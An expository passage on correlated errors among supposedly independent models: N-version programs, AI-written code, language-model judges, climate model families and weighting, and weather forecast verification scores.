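The reply is convincing about independence, at least for small programs like these, but several versions can still be worth having. In Knight and Leveson's data, the failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, which is about 17 times lower. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been more than 600 times lower.

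This difference matters most where failure could kill people. US regulators require critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours (over 100,000 years). Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low failure rates.

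### Nine programs for finding oil

Scientists often have no reference program to compare theirs with. Between 1990 and 1994, Les Hatton and Andy Roberts studied how closely commercial programs agree when they process seismic data, the echoes that oil companies use to map underground rock. Rival companies had developed the programs in secret, but largely from the same published mathematics. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how nine of these programs processed the same data, with a 46-page document fixing every setting.

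The processing had 14 main stages, and Hatton and Roberts compared the results along the way:

| Stage | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|
| Reading the data from tape | 0.001% |
| Fourth | about 8% |
| Sixth to tenth | 30–100% |
| After data compression | about 20% |
| Last, when geologists inspect the results | about 100% |

Agreement between the programs' results fell from six significant figures to one, but geologists needed two or three for some of their conclusions. The final pictures differed enough that they could have led a company to drill a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

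A single program run on different computers had agreed to four figures, so rounding was not the main cause. Some programs had shifted the data by one or two positions, a common programming mistake, and Hatton and Roberts corrected for this before calculating the differences. They reported several of the remaining discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault in every case. Correcting the fault removed the discrepancy.

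Different programs were furthest from the rest at different stages, so no single program caused the disagreement. The results also fell into groups, and without a known answer nobody could tell whether the programs in a group agreed because they were right or because they shared a mistake. Comparing programs was therefore a good way to find faults but could not show that any program was free of them. Hatton still recommended it, because scientists usually just copied one another's software.

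### Programs written by AI

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost, but large language models have made it cheap (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs by themselves. They paired each of 23 models with each of three programming languages, for 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million inputs.

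Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was again in the geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

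The last column of this table follows from the failure rates in the two experiments:

| Failures per million inputs | One program | Vote of three | Vote of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 students | 700 | 40 | about 1 |
| 48 AI-written programs | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

The AI-written programs were more reliable on average, but voting improved them only threefold. Voting helped most with faults that only one program had. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. However, these results cover only one problem, and its specification has been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data.

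*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) evaluates code from twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions hardly helped at all. No combination did better than the best single model.

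### When two models give the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests provide much more data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42% compared with 13%.

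Random picking is a low standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would often choose the same ones. But when models agree on a wrong answer, anyone who relies on their agreement is misled, whatever the cause.

On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On the smaller leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' fitted formula predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Using models from different companies therefore gives only limited protection against shared errors.

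*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

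Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this trend. Suppose the key is wrong on three questions in 100. A model that scores 60% has mostly made real errors, but for a model that scores 95%, three of the five errors may be the key's, and every other good model will be marked wrong on the same three. Nogueira and colleagues, who tested programs by running them, found instead that stronger models failed in less similar ways. They did not include the largest models, so the question remains open.

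### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the judge would make the same mistake on 15 of the other 30. If the judge is otherwise accurate, it will mark those 15 answers correct and score the model at 85. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

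In an example from Goel and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model to be correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in the study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked a panel of nine language models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people,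 and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable. But human disagreement explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Questions that are easy for people may be hard for language models in general. If so, Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to the models.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

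Newer models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on 400 pairs of responses. Each model picked the better response more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. That figure is imprecise because there were so few errors to count.

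Weaker models' errors were more independent but also more frequent. On the same 400 pairs, a mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. On a second test, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring which errors the judges share on a small set of examples with trusted answers. This helps only if the judges share errors in the same way on unchecked questions.

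## Shared code and shared errors in climate models

The 27 students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked independently and still made some of the same mistakes. Climate modellers work less independently because they borrow one another's code and formulas, so their models may agree partly because they derive from the same earlier models.

### Dozens of models in one project

Since the 1990s, climate centres around the world have run the same experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The organisers specify the inputs, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air each year, and each centre runs its own model with them. Since the third round, anyone has been able to download the results. *ClimateSet* (Kaltenborn, Lange et al., 2023) counts 58 models in the sixth round with projections of the coming decades. The IPCC relies heavily on these projections.

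One way to estimate the uncertainty in climate projections is to count models. If nine models in ten put the warming between 2 and 5 °C, a researcher using this method would infer a 90% chance that the real warming will fall in that range. *Quantifying uncertainty in climate projections with conformal ensembles* (Harris and Sriver, 2024) describes this kind of analysis as ubiquitous in climate science.

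The inference would be reasonable if the models were a random sample of all the plausible ways of representing the climate, but they are not. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that CMIP takes contributions from whichever institutions have the resources and interest to take part. Climate scientists therefore call the collection an "ensemble of opportunity". Some centres submit several versions of one model, and each version adds to the count.

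### How models descend from one another

New climate models are often built from older ones. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced this shared ancestry. The Australian model ACCESS-CM2 and the South Korean K-ACE both use the UK Met Office's atmosphere model. Scientists in Hamburg created the atmosphere model ECHAM by adapting the European weather centre's forecasting model for climate, and modellers in Italy and China later built their own climate models around ECHAM. Someone who downloads results from several countries' models may not realise that the atmosphere models are closely related.

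Groups can also share errors without sharing code. They program the same published formulas for clouds and rain, check their models against the same measurements, and hire one another's scientists, who bring their methods with them.

Some sharing is harmless. Every model should use the same laws of fluid motion, because these are well tested. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that models should agree on whatever measurements have settled, and that independence is useful only for questions measurements leave open, such as how clouds respond to warming.

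### Family trees from results and from code

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) looked for related models by comparing their results. They took control simulations, in which greenhouse gases stay constant, and measured how much the models differed from one another in their patterns of temperature or rainfall. A clustering program joined the most similar models, then the next most similar, until it had built a tree. Models from the same institution were close together on the tree, as were models that used versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model.

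Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, extended the family tree of models to the fifth round. Most of the new models were strongly tied to their predecessors. They also matched observations better than older models did, and the worst models had disappeared, so modelers probably kept some features because they worked well.

Kuma and colleagues instead reconstructed the code's history, mostly from published descriptions, because few models have public source code. They traced 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, back to their oldest ancestors and found 14 families. Kuma (2023), presenting the finished study, counted 12 main families. The three largest descend from an American model called CCM, the European weather centre's model and the British atmosphere model. Together they supplied about 70% of the model versions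 in CMIP's sixth round, compared with about half in the third and fifth. CCM's code is public and the European code is widely licensed, so a model can become common because it is easy to obtain, even if it is not the most accurate.

Grouping models by their output agrees well with grouping them by their shared components when the models are close relatives. In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) built a family tree of 33 CMIP6 models using only maps of average temperature and air pressure. The tree grouped models that share components, and two versions of the Canadian model were about as similar as two runs of a single model.

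Distantly related models tend to be less alike. Kuma and colleagues found that six models of the British family had similar cloud responses and that all six were more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the average model. But the sensitivities of the 17 models in the CCM family were spread widely on both sides of the average. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research centre, points out that each group tunes the components it borrows, which can substantially change how those components behave. Some related models may also share little of their original code, which Kuma and colleagues did not try to measure.

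Two unrelated models may also produce similar results because both are right, which can wrongly suggest a relationship. Kuma and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which researchers generated artificial river models with a known ancestry and tried to recover it from the output, but could not reconstruct the whole family tree.

### How many models there really are

Suppose that N models have errors of the same typical size σ, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the models' average error is then

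(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For independent models it would be σ²/N. The N related models therefore reduce the error only as much as a smaller number of independent ones would:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 30 models and ρ = 0.3, this effective number is 30/9.7, or about 3. If each model is typically wrong by 1 °C, averaging 30 independent models would cut the error to 0.18 °C, but averaging these 30 leaves an error of 0.57 °C. Adding more models would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here.

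In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated the effective number of 24 third-round models at about 8, based on how similar the models' errors were. In the formula above, that corresponds to an average correlation of 0.09, so 0.3 may be too pessimistic for those models. A later analysis of the fifth round also found far fewer independent models than the total.

Models can have correlated errors without sharing a flaw. A model's error is its result minus the measurement, and the measurement includes the Earth's chance swings, such as a run of warm years in the Pacific. Suppose 30 models are perfect and have swings as large as the Earth's, but at different times. Half the variance of each error then comes from the model's swings and half from the Earth's. The Earth's half is the same for every model, so ρ is 0.5, and the formula counts the 30 perfect models as about two. Averaging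 over many years reduces this effect, but Abramowitz and colleagues warn that some natural swings may last longer than the records.

Shared errors also make the range of projections too narrow, because an error common to all the models doesn't appear in the differences between them. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2018) derives a correction that divides the variance between the models' projections by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between those projections. The corrected range is about 20% wider when r is 0.3, twice as wide when it is 0.75, and ten times as wide when it is 0.99.

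Jewson and Hawkins applied the correction to projections of British temperatures from 15 models, using four values of r from 0 to 0.75. They had no real idea which value was right and wrote that r might even be 0.99. They considered r "effectively impossible" to estimate at the time. Estimating it would require comparing many genuine forecasts with what happened. So the correction shows how much shared errors could matter, but doesn't provide a trustworthy range.

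### Giving relatives less weight

One remedy is to keep a single model from each centre. This may discard a model that really differs from the centre's others, while keeping close relatives from two centres that share code. Kuma and colleagues prefer to give each family the same total weight and divide it among the members. They also tried a finer version that divides the weight at each branch of the tree, and got very similar results.

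In a plain average of the models, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide rose from 3.3 °C in the fifth round to 3.8 °C in the sixth. Weighting the models by ancestry reduced this difference from 0.47 to 0.06 °C, which suggests that much of the rise came from counting some related models too often. But the same weighting widened the difference in the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, from 0.11 to 0.19 watts per square metre. Agreement between the two rounds also doesn't show that either is right.

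Brunner and colleagues weight each model by both its accuracy and its independence:

w_i = exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²))

D_i is the distance between model i and the measurements, calculated from maps of temperature and air pressure. S_ij is the distance between model i and another model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. σ_D and σ_S determine what counts as close. If a model has one exact copy and no other similar models, the denominator is 2, so each of the two gets half the weight it would have alone. In the numerator, a model at distance σ_D from the measurements keeps 37% of the full weight, and one at twice that distance keeps 2%.

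With these weights, the best model counted about four times as much as it would in a plain average, and the three worst counted less than a twentieth as much. Under a scenario of very high emissions, the weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7 °C. It also narrowed the likely range by 13%, to 3.1–4.6 °C.

Other researchers select a subset of models. Abramowitz and colleagues report that choosing models for accuracy alone, without accounting for how similar they are, can produce a worse average than choosing them at random. The best subset changes with the variable, the region, the period and even the set of measurements.

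The adjustment is sometimes small compared with the remaining uncertainty. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (Huang, Hammerling and colleagues, 2020) estimated the dependence between models as part of a larger statistical analysis. Its projected temperature for late this century was about 0.8 °C below the plain average for central North America and about 0.5 °C above it for East Asia, with 90% ranges 3 to 6 °C wide.

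### Treating one model as the truth

Nobody can check such weights against the climate of 2090, so researchers remove one model from the set and let it stand in for the Earth. They treat its simulated past as the measured record and use it to weight the remaining models. Then they compare the weighted projection with the removed model's simulated future, and repeat the test with another model in its place.

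Brunner and colleagues tested the weighting by using 27 fifth-round models as stand-ins for the real climate, leaving out each one's direct relatives in the sixth round. Weighting typically improved the projections' score by 12 to 22%, depending on the scenario and period, but in about 15% of cases it worsened the score, by up to about 25%. When the Japanese model MIROC-ESM was the stand-in, weighting based on its past climate lowered the projected warming, but MIROC-ESM then warmed more than the unweighted average.

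The test can also expose a bad way of choosing models. Abramowitz and colleagues describe subsets of models chosen to match average temperatures from 1956 to 2013, which also did well in the simulated future. Subsets chosen to match the temperature trend fitted the past well, but the improvement did not carry over to the simulated future.

The test can't reveal an error common to all the models. Suppose every model omits a process that will add half a degree of warming. The model standing in for the Earth omits it too, so the other models can predict its future accurately and the weights pass the test. But every projection for the real Earth is still half a degree too low. Leaving out closely related models doesn't help, because unrelated models can omit the same process. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call success in the test "necessary but not sufficient".

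This is a practical problem in the tropical Pacific, where hardly any simulation matches the measured pattern of warming. If one model's output were treated as the truth, it would almost never match how the Pacific has behaved.

Statisticians can allow for such errors but must assume their size. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models*, add a term for the difference between the Earth and the models' consensus. They set its size to κ times the spread between the models, where κ is at least 1. Estimating κ for a projection would require measurements of the future. Huang and colleagues set κ to 1 because they did not know how adequate the models were, which amounts to treating the Earth as one more model.

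### Models that warm too fast

Several sixth-round models warmed much more than other evidence supports. One of them, CESM2 from the CCM family, also simulated a last ice age that was far too cold. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, the higher average sensitivity in the sixth round came mainly from the six models of the British family and about as many from the CCM family. If related models share the same doubtful treatment of clouds, a simple average across models counts that treatment several times.

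In its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped using the models' average and spread to estimate climate sensitivity. It instead combined evidence from physical processes, the warming since 1850 and ancient climates to reach a best estimate of 3 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. It also used past warming to adjust its main projections of global temperature. But Kuma and colleagues note that other parts of the report still used plain averages. In 2022 Hausfather and four other climate scientists warned in *Nature* that researchers studying the effects of climate change often used plain averages too, and so risked exaggerating those effects. They suggested leaving out the hottest models, or asking what happens at 2 °C of warming instead of in a particular year.

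Brunner and colleagues' weights also count against the hot models, with below-average weight for every model that has more than 2.5 °C of short-term warming from doubled carbon dioxide. However, half of the accuracy score came from the temperature trend between 1980 and 2014. If natural variation held down the measured warming in those years, as Gyuleva and colleagues found, the weights were too low for models that warm quickly. Brunner and colleagues combined the trend with other measures partly because chance affects it. The trend differed about as much between runs of one model as between models.

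The organisers of CMIP's seventh round, now under way, have chosen a short list of experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, for centres to run early enough to inform the IPCC's next report. They also want more models to start from carbon dioxide emissions instead of a concentration set in advance, so that the projections include uncertainty about how much the land and oceans absorb. New software is meant to compare the results with measurements soon after centres submit them, which should expose some poor models sooner. Large families of models can still dominate the average, because centres still volunteer their models.

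### Does agreement confirm anything?

Suppose a climate model is four times as likely to show drying in a region that will dry as in one that won't. If the model shows drying, someone who began with even odds should put the chance of drying at 80%. A second, independent model that also shows drying raises it to 94%, but an exact copy of the first leaves it at 80%. Real climate models are somewhere between independent and identical, and philosophers disagree about how much their agreement should raise our confidence.

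In 2011 Wendy Parker examined several arguments that agreement among climate models justifies more confidence in a projection. She concluded that none of them worked for the models then in use. One argument requires good reason to think that at least one model in the set is right on that point. Another requires that the models would be unlikely to agree if they were wrong, which is doubtful when they were developed from the same earlier models and share limitations.

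Elisabeth Lloyd argues that agreement among climate models can increase confidence in the physics they share. The models all include the heat-trapping effect of greenhouse gases but represent clouds, oceans and other processes differently, and separate evidence supports many of these parts. If they all reproduce the observed warming, in her view, this is evidence that greenhouse gases caused it. But the argument is stronger for the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet than for any particular amount of warming, which depends heavily on clouds.

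Eric Winsberg, drawing on work by philosopher Jonah Schupbach, argues that a second model is useful if it rules out another explanation for the first one's result, even if the two models aren't statistically independent. Suppose a model projects less rain in Spain, and a critic suspects that its grid is too coarse to represent the mountains. Getting the same result on a finer grid would rule out the coarse grid as the explanation, even though nearly all the code is identical. Getting it from an unrelated model with an equally coarse grid would not.

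Winsberg's account seems the most useful of the three because it focuses on how the models differ instead of how many there are. It doesn't remove Parker's difficulty, since no comparison can rule out an explanation that applies to every model, and nobody assembled CMIP to answer a particular list of objections. Models have continued to project warming from greenhouse gases through changes to every major component, and laboratory physics and past projections that came true also support this result. Agreement on the amount of warming is weaker evidence, because a dozen models that use the same cloud formulas can't show that those formulas are right, even if they represent the ocean very differently.

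## Scoring weather forecasts every day

Climate scientists argue about how much agreement between models should count as evidence because they can't wait long enough to find out which models are right. Weather forecasters find out in a few days. A centre can't change Tuesday's forecast for Friday once it has issued it, and on Friday thermometers, weather balloons and satellites measure the actual weather. A centre that runs two forecasts a day, and scores each at ten lead times from one to ten days ahead, gets 7,300 scores a year for every quantity it predicts. By comparison, the Livermore fusion laser fires about ten full-scale shots a year, and Hausfather and colleagues had 17 old climate projections to check. No other large simulation has a record comparable to that of weather forecasting, although the 7,300 scores are not independent tests, because one day's weather resembles the next.

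The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, sets common rules for forecast verification so that centres can't choose the scores that make them look best. WMO (2023) requires centres to calculate scores daily and report them monthly, using the same regions, grid, weather-balloon stations and long-term averages. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) collects the results for single forecasts, and the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) collects those for ensembles. The system depends partly on trust, because each centre calculates its own scores, and ECMWF and JMA are among the centres being compared. But WMO also asks centres that receive one another's forecasts to score them, which should make cheating hard to hide.

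### From errors to scores

One required score is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √( Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ )

Here fᵢ is the forecast at place i, oᵢ is what happened there, and wᵢ is a weight. Grid cells measured in degrees get narrower towards the poles, so the weight is the cosine of the latitude. If three equally weighted places have errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees, the average error is 2 but the RMSE is 2.4, because squaring makes large errors count for more.

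A forecast may also have a small error because the weather was easy to predict. A *skill score* therefore compares it with a simple alternative, such as the long-term average for the date or the assumption that today's weather will continue:

Skill = 1 − RMSE² / RMSE_ref²

If the forecast has an RMSE of 2 and the long-term average has one of 4, the skill is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one with the same error as the long-term average scores 0.

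The *anomaly correlation* measures whether the forecast has the right pattern of departures from normal. Without the weights and a correction for the average departure, which appear in WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012), the formula is

AC = Σ (fᵢ − cᵢ)(oᵢ − cᵢ) / √( Σ (fᵢ − cᵢ)² × Σ (oᵢ − cᵢ)² )

where cᵢ is the long-term average. Subtracting it means that forecasters get no credit for knowing that Norway is colder than Spain. Suppose a forecast puts one city 2 degrees above normal and two others 1 degree below, and the real departures are 4 above and 2 below. The anomaly correlation is a perfect 1, although every temperature was wrong. Centres therefore report it alongside the RMSE.

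### Scoring a probability

Small errors in the starting conditions grow, so centres also run ensembles. ECMWF runs its model 50 times with slightly different starting conditions and parametrizations. If 35 of the 50 runs produce rain, the forecast chance of rain is 70%.

The *Brier score* for such a forecast is (P − O)², where P is the stated probability and O is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% therefore expects an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 100% instead would raise the expected score to 0.30. Statisticians call a score *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe.

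For a quantity such as temperature, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared difference between F(z) and H(z) over all temperatures z. F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and H(z) is 0 below the temperature that occurred and 1 at or above it. Suppose three runs predict 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 21. Between 18 and 20, F is 1/3 and H is 0, so the squared difference is 1/9, which contributes 2/9 over the two degrees. The next degree contributes 4/9 and the last one 1/9, for a total of 0.78. A single forecast of 20 degrees would score 1, because the CRPS is then the size of the error.

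### Whether the spread matches the error

If an ensemble is realistic, the real weather should behave like one more run. The typical distance between the ensemble's average and the real weather (the error) should then equal the typical distance between that average and the individual runs (the spread). JMA's *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024) gives sample figures for air pressure in October 2003. One day ahead, the error was 1.7 hectopascals and the spread was 2.1, so the ensemble was too wide. Five days ahead, the two nearly matched, with an error of 5.4 and a spread of 5.5.

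An ensemble's spread can match its error on average without distinguishing safe forecasts from doubtful ones. If the error is 1 on settled days and 7 on equally many stormy ones, the RMSE is 5, so an ensemble with a spread of 5 every day would match it. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups forecasts by their spread and checks the error in each group. The leading models generally predict the size of their errors well six days ahead, but only moderately well one day ahead.

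Forecasters can check probabilities in the same way. In JMA's sample, when 12 of 25 runs predicted unusually high pressure for the next day, implying a 48% chance, the high pressure occurred only about 25% of the time. When all 25 runs predicted it, it occurred 97% of the time. A weather centre can find such an error within a month or so, correct it and test the correction on new weather.

### What counts as the truth

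Balloons and thermometers measure only a small part of the atmosphere, so forecasting centres often compare a forecast with an *analysis*, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. To make one, a centre takes a forecast from a few hours earlier and adjusts it to fit the latest measurements. For a *reanalysis*, it applies one fixed version of this method to decades of old measurements. ECMWF's current reanalysis is ERA5.

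The "truth" in these comparisons is therefore partly produced by a model. This is usually the model under test, because WMO tells each centre to use its own analysis. If a model is always a degree too warm over an ocean with few measurements, the analysis may be too warm as well, and then the error doesn't show up in the score. A new version of the model also changes the analysis. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a change after ECMWF's upgrade in May 2026.

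Scores against weather stations avoid this problem but have others. A thermometer measures one spot, while ECMWF's model gives one value for a cell about nine kilometres wide. A station in a valley 300 metres below the cell's average height will normally be about 2 degrees warmer than the cell's value, and centres have to correct for this. They also have to discard faulty readings. ECMWF rejects a temperature that differs from its forecast by more than 25 degrees, which is unlikely to hide many real forecast errors. WMO recommends excluding balloon measurements that a centre's own analysis has rejected. This is riskier, because a serious error in the model might lead the centre to reject a correct measurement.

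Scoring forecasts against analyses rather than measurements can change the ranking. Haiden and colleagues report that for tropical winds about 1.5 kilometres up, ECMWF does not lead at two days ahead when each centre's forecasts are compared with its own analysis. Compared with balloon measurements, ECMWF's tropical wind forecasts have the smallest overall error. They explain that smoother forecasts and analyses can lower the RMSE, and that this helps less when forecasts are compared with real measurements.

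### How a useful forecast can score badly

Smoothness helps because of what forecasters call the *double penalty*. Suppose a storm drops 40 millimetres of rain on town A and none on nearby town B:

| Forecast | Rain at A | Rain at B | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm in the wrong town | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| No storm | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Moderate rain in both | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first forecast correctly predicted a violent storm but placed it a few kilometres off. It scores worst because it is penalised twice, once for missing the rain at A and once for predicting rain that never fell at B. The blurred forecast scores best, although neither town got 20 millimetres of rain and a drain sized for that amount would leave A flooded.

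Averaging an ensemble blurs the forecast, because storms in different places turn into light rain everywhere. The average is a sensible best guess for each town but a poor picture of the weather. Probabilities express the same uncertainty while still showing that a storm is possible. If a storm hits one of two towns, a forecast of a 50% chance in each has an average Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, compared with 0.5 for forecasting no storm and 1 for being certain about the wrong town. For tropical cyclones, ECMWF measures the distance between the predicted and actual centres, so a near miss counts as a small error. WMO also recommends reporting how much the forecast varies from place to place compared with the analysis, which can reveal blurring.

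### Judging forecasters only by disasters

People tend to ask about forecasts after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press praised economists who had predicted it. A fair assessment would also have counted their predictions of crises that never came.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The best possible forecaster knows the predictable part exactly. The "extremist" knows it too, but adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast.

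| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the long-term average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best when only extreme outcomes are counted. Outcomes are usually extreme partly because the unpredictable part was unusually large, so even a perfect forecaster will seem to have underestimated them. The effect disappears when the outcomes are mostly predictable. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in a shop that checks its sales forecasts only on days when the strawberries sell out.

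The remedy is to score every case but give high values more weight. Lerch and colleagues use a version of the CRPS that adds up errors only at thresholds above a chosen level. Days without a disaster still count, so a false alarm worsens the score. With this version, the best forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

Even a fair score needs a large enough sample of extreme events. ECMWF's main score for severe weather treats a value as extreme if it is in the top 5% for that station, which happens about 18 days a year. A good score is therefore only indirect evidence of how well ECMWF would forecast a once-in-a-century storm.

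### Fifty years of results

ECMWF's forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade. Rabier's *50 years of ECMWF* shows that a seven-day forecast in 2020 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2000. Haiden and colleagues report that the share of five-day forecasts with large temperature errors (a continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, above 5 degrees) fell from about 7% to 3% over the last 20 years. The average error in a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead is now just under 150 kilometres, the lowest so far.

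Forecasts may improve in a given year partly because the weather was easier to predict. ECMWF's six-day forecasts recently had their lowest errors yet in both hemispheres, but weather in the southern hemisphere had also become slightly more persistent, which probably helped. ECMWF therefore compares its forecasts with those the unchanging ERA5 system makes for the same days. If both improve, the weather was probably easier to predict, but if only the current model's forecasts improve, the improvement is due to the upgrade.

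Forecasts made months ahead have a much weaker record. In May 2024, ECMWF's seasonal model predicted 23 Atlantic tropical storms, give or take 4, with about twice the usual total energy. There were 18, with about 20% more energy than usual. The model correctly predicted an active season but greatly overestimated how active it would be. Good scores on forecasts a few days ahead are therefore weak evidence that seasonal forecasts will be accurate, even when both come from the same centre and closely related models.

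### Accepting a new version

ECMWF replaces its model every year or two, and each new version could make some forecasts worse. Before the November 2024 upgrade, developers ran the new version on weather from June 2022 to August 2024 and compared it with the old one on a *scorecard*, a table with a cell for each combination of quantity, region, lead time and score. The ensemble forecasts improved in 73% of the comparisons. Results in the tropics were mixed, and Haiden and colleagues describe the final settings as a compromise between different kinds of evidence.

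Some differences on a scorecard will be due to luck. To help identify them, WMO suggests drawing days at random from the test period, with repeats, and recalculating the difference between the versions many times. The analyst draws the days in blocks of three, because treating neighbouring days as independent would make the result look too certain. If the middle 90% of the recalculated differences all favour the new version, luck is an unlikely explanation. A consistent pattern across many cells of the scorecard is still better evidence than a single cell.

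Developers who adjust a model after seeing its scorecard are partly calibrating it, so new weather provides a better test. ECMWF declared the next version of its forecasting model ready in September 2025 and began months of scientific and technical testing. By 18 February 2026 it was running the new version in parallel with the old one and sending users the results, according to ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026). It switched to the new version on 12 May and introduced new versions of its machine-learning models the same day.

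The 2024 upgrade also did well on new weather. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports about 10% fewer large errors in temperature and wind, and the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from any single upgrade since 2011. In comments printed in the report, a committee representing the member countries noted that other centres still had better short-range forecasts of some surface weather, especially rain, and that the ensemble's spread of cyclone positions had gone from too narrow to too wide.

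ECMWF also keeps public lists of known faults, which it updated for the May release, according to its *Blog from May, 2026* (2026). Good average scores don't rule out such faults. The 2024 version improved the wind scores partly by widening the ensemble's spread near the ground, but after the launch some individual runs turned out to be producing rather extreme weather. Haiden and colleagues expect a later version to reduce the spread again.

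## Machine-learning weather models under the same scoring

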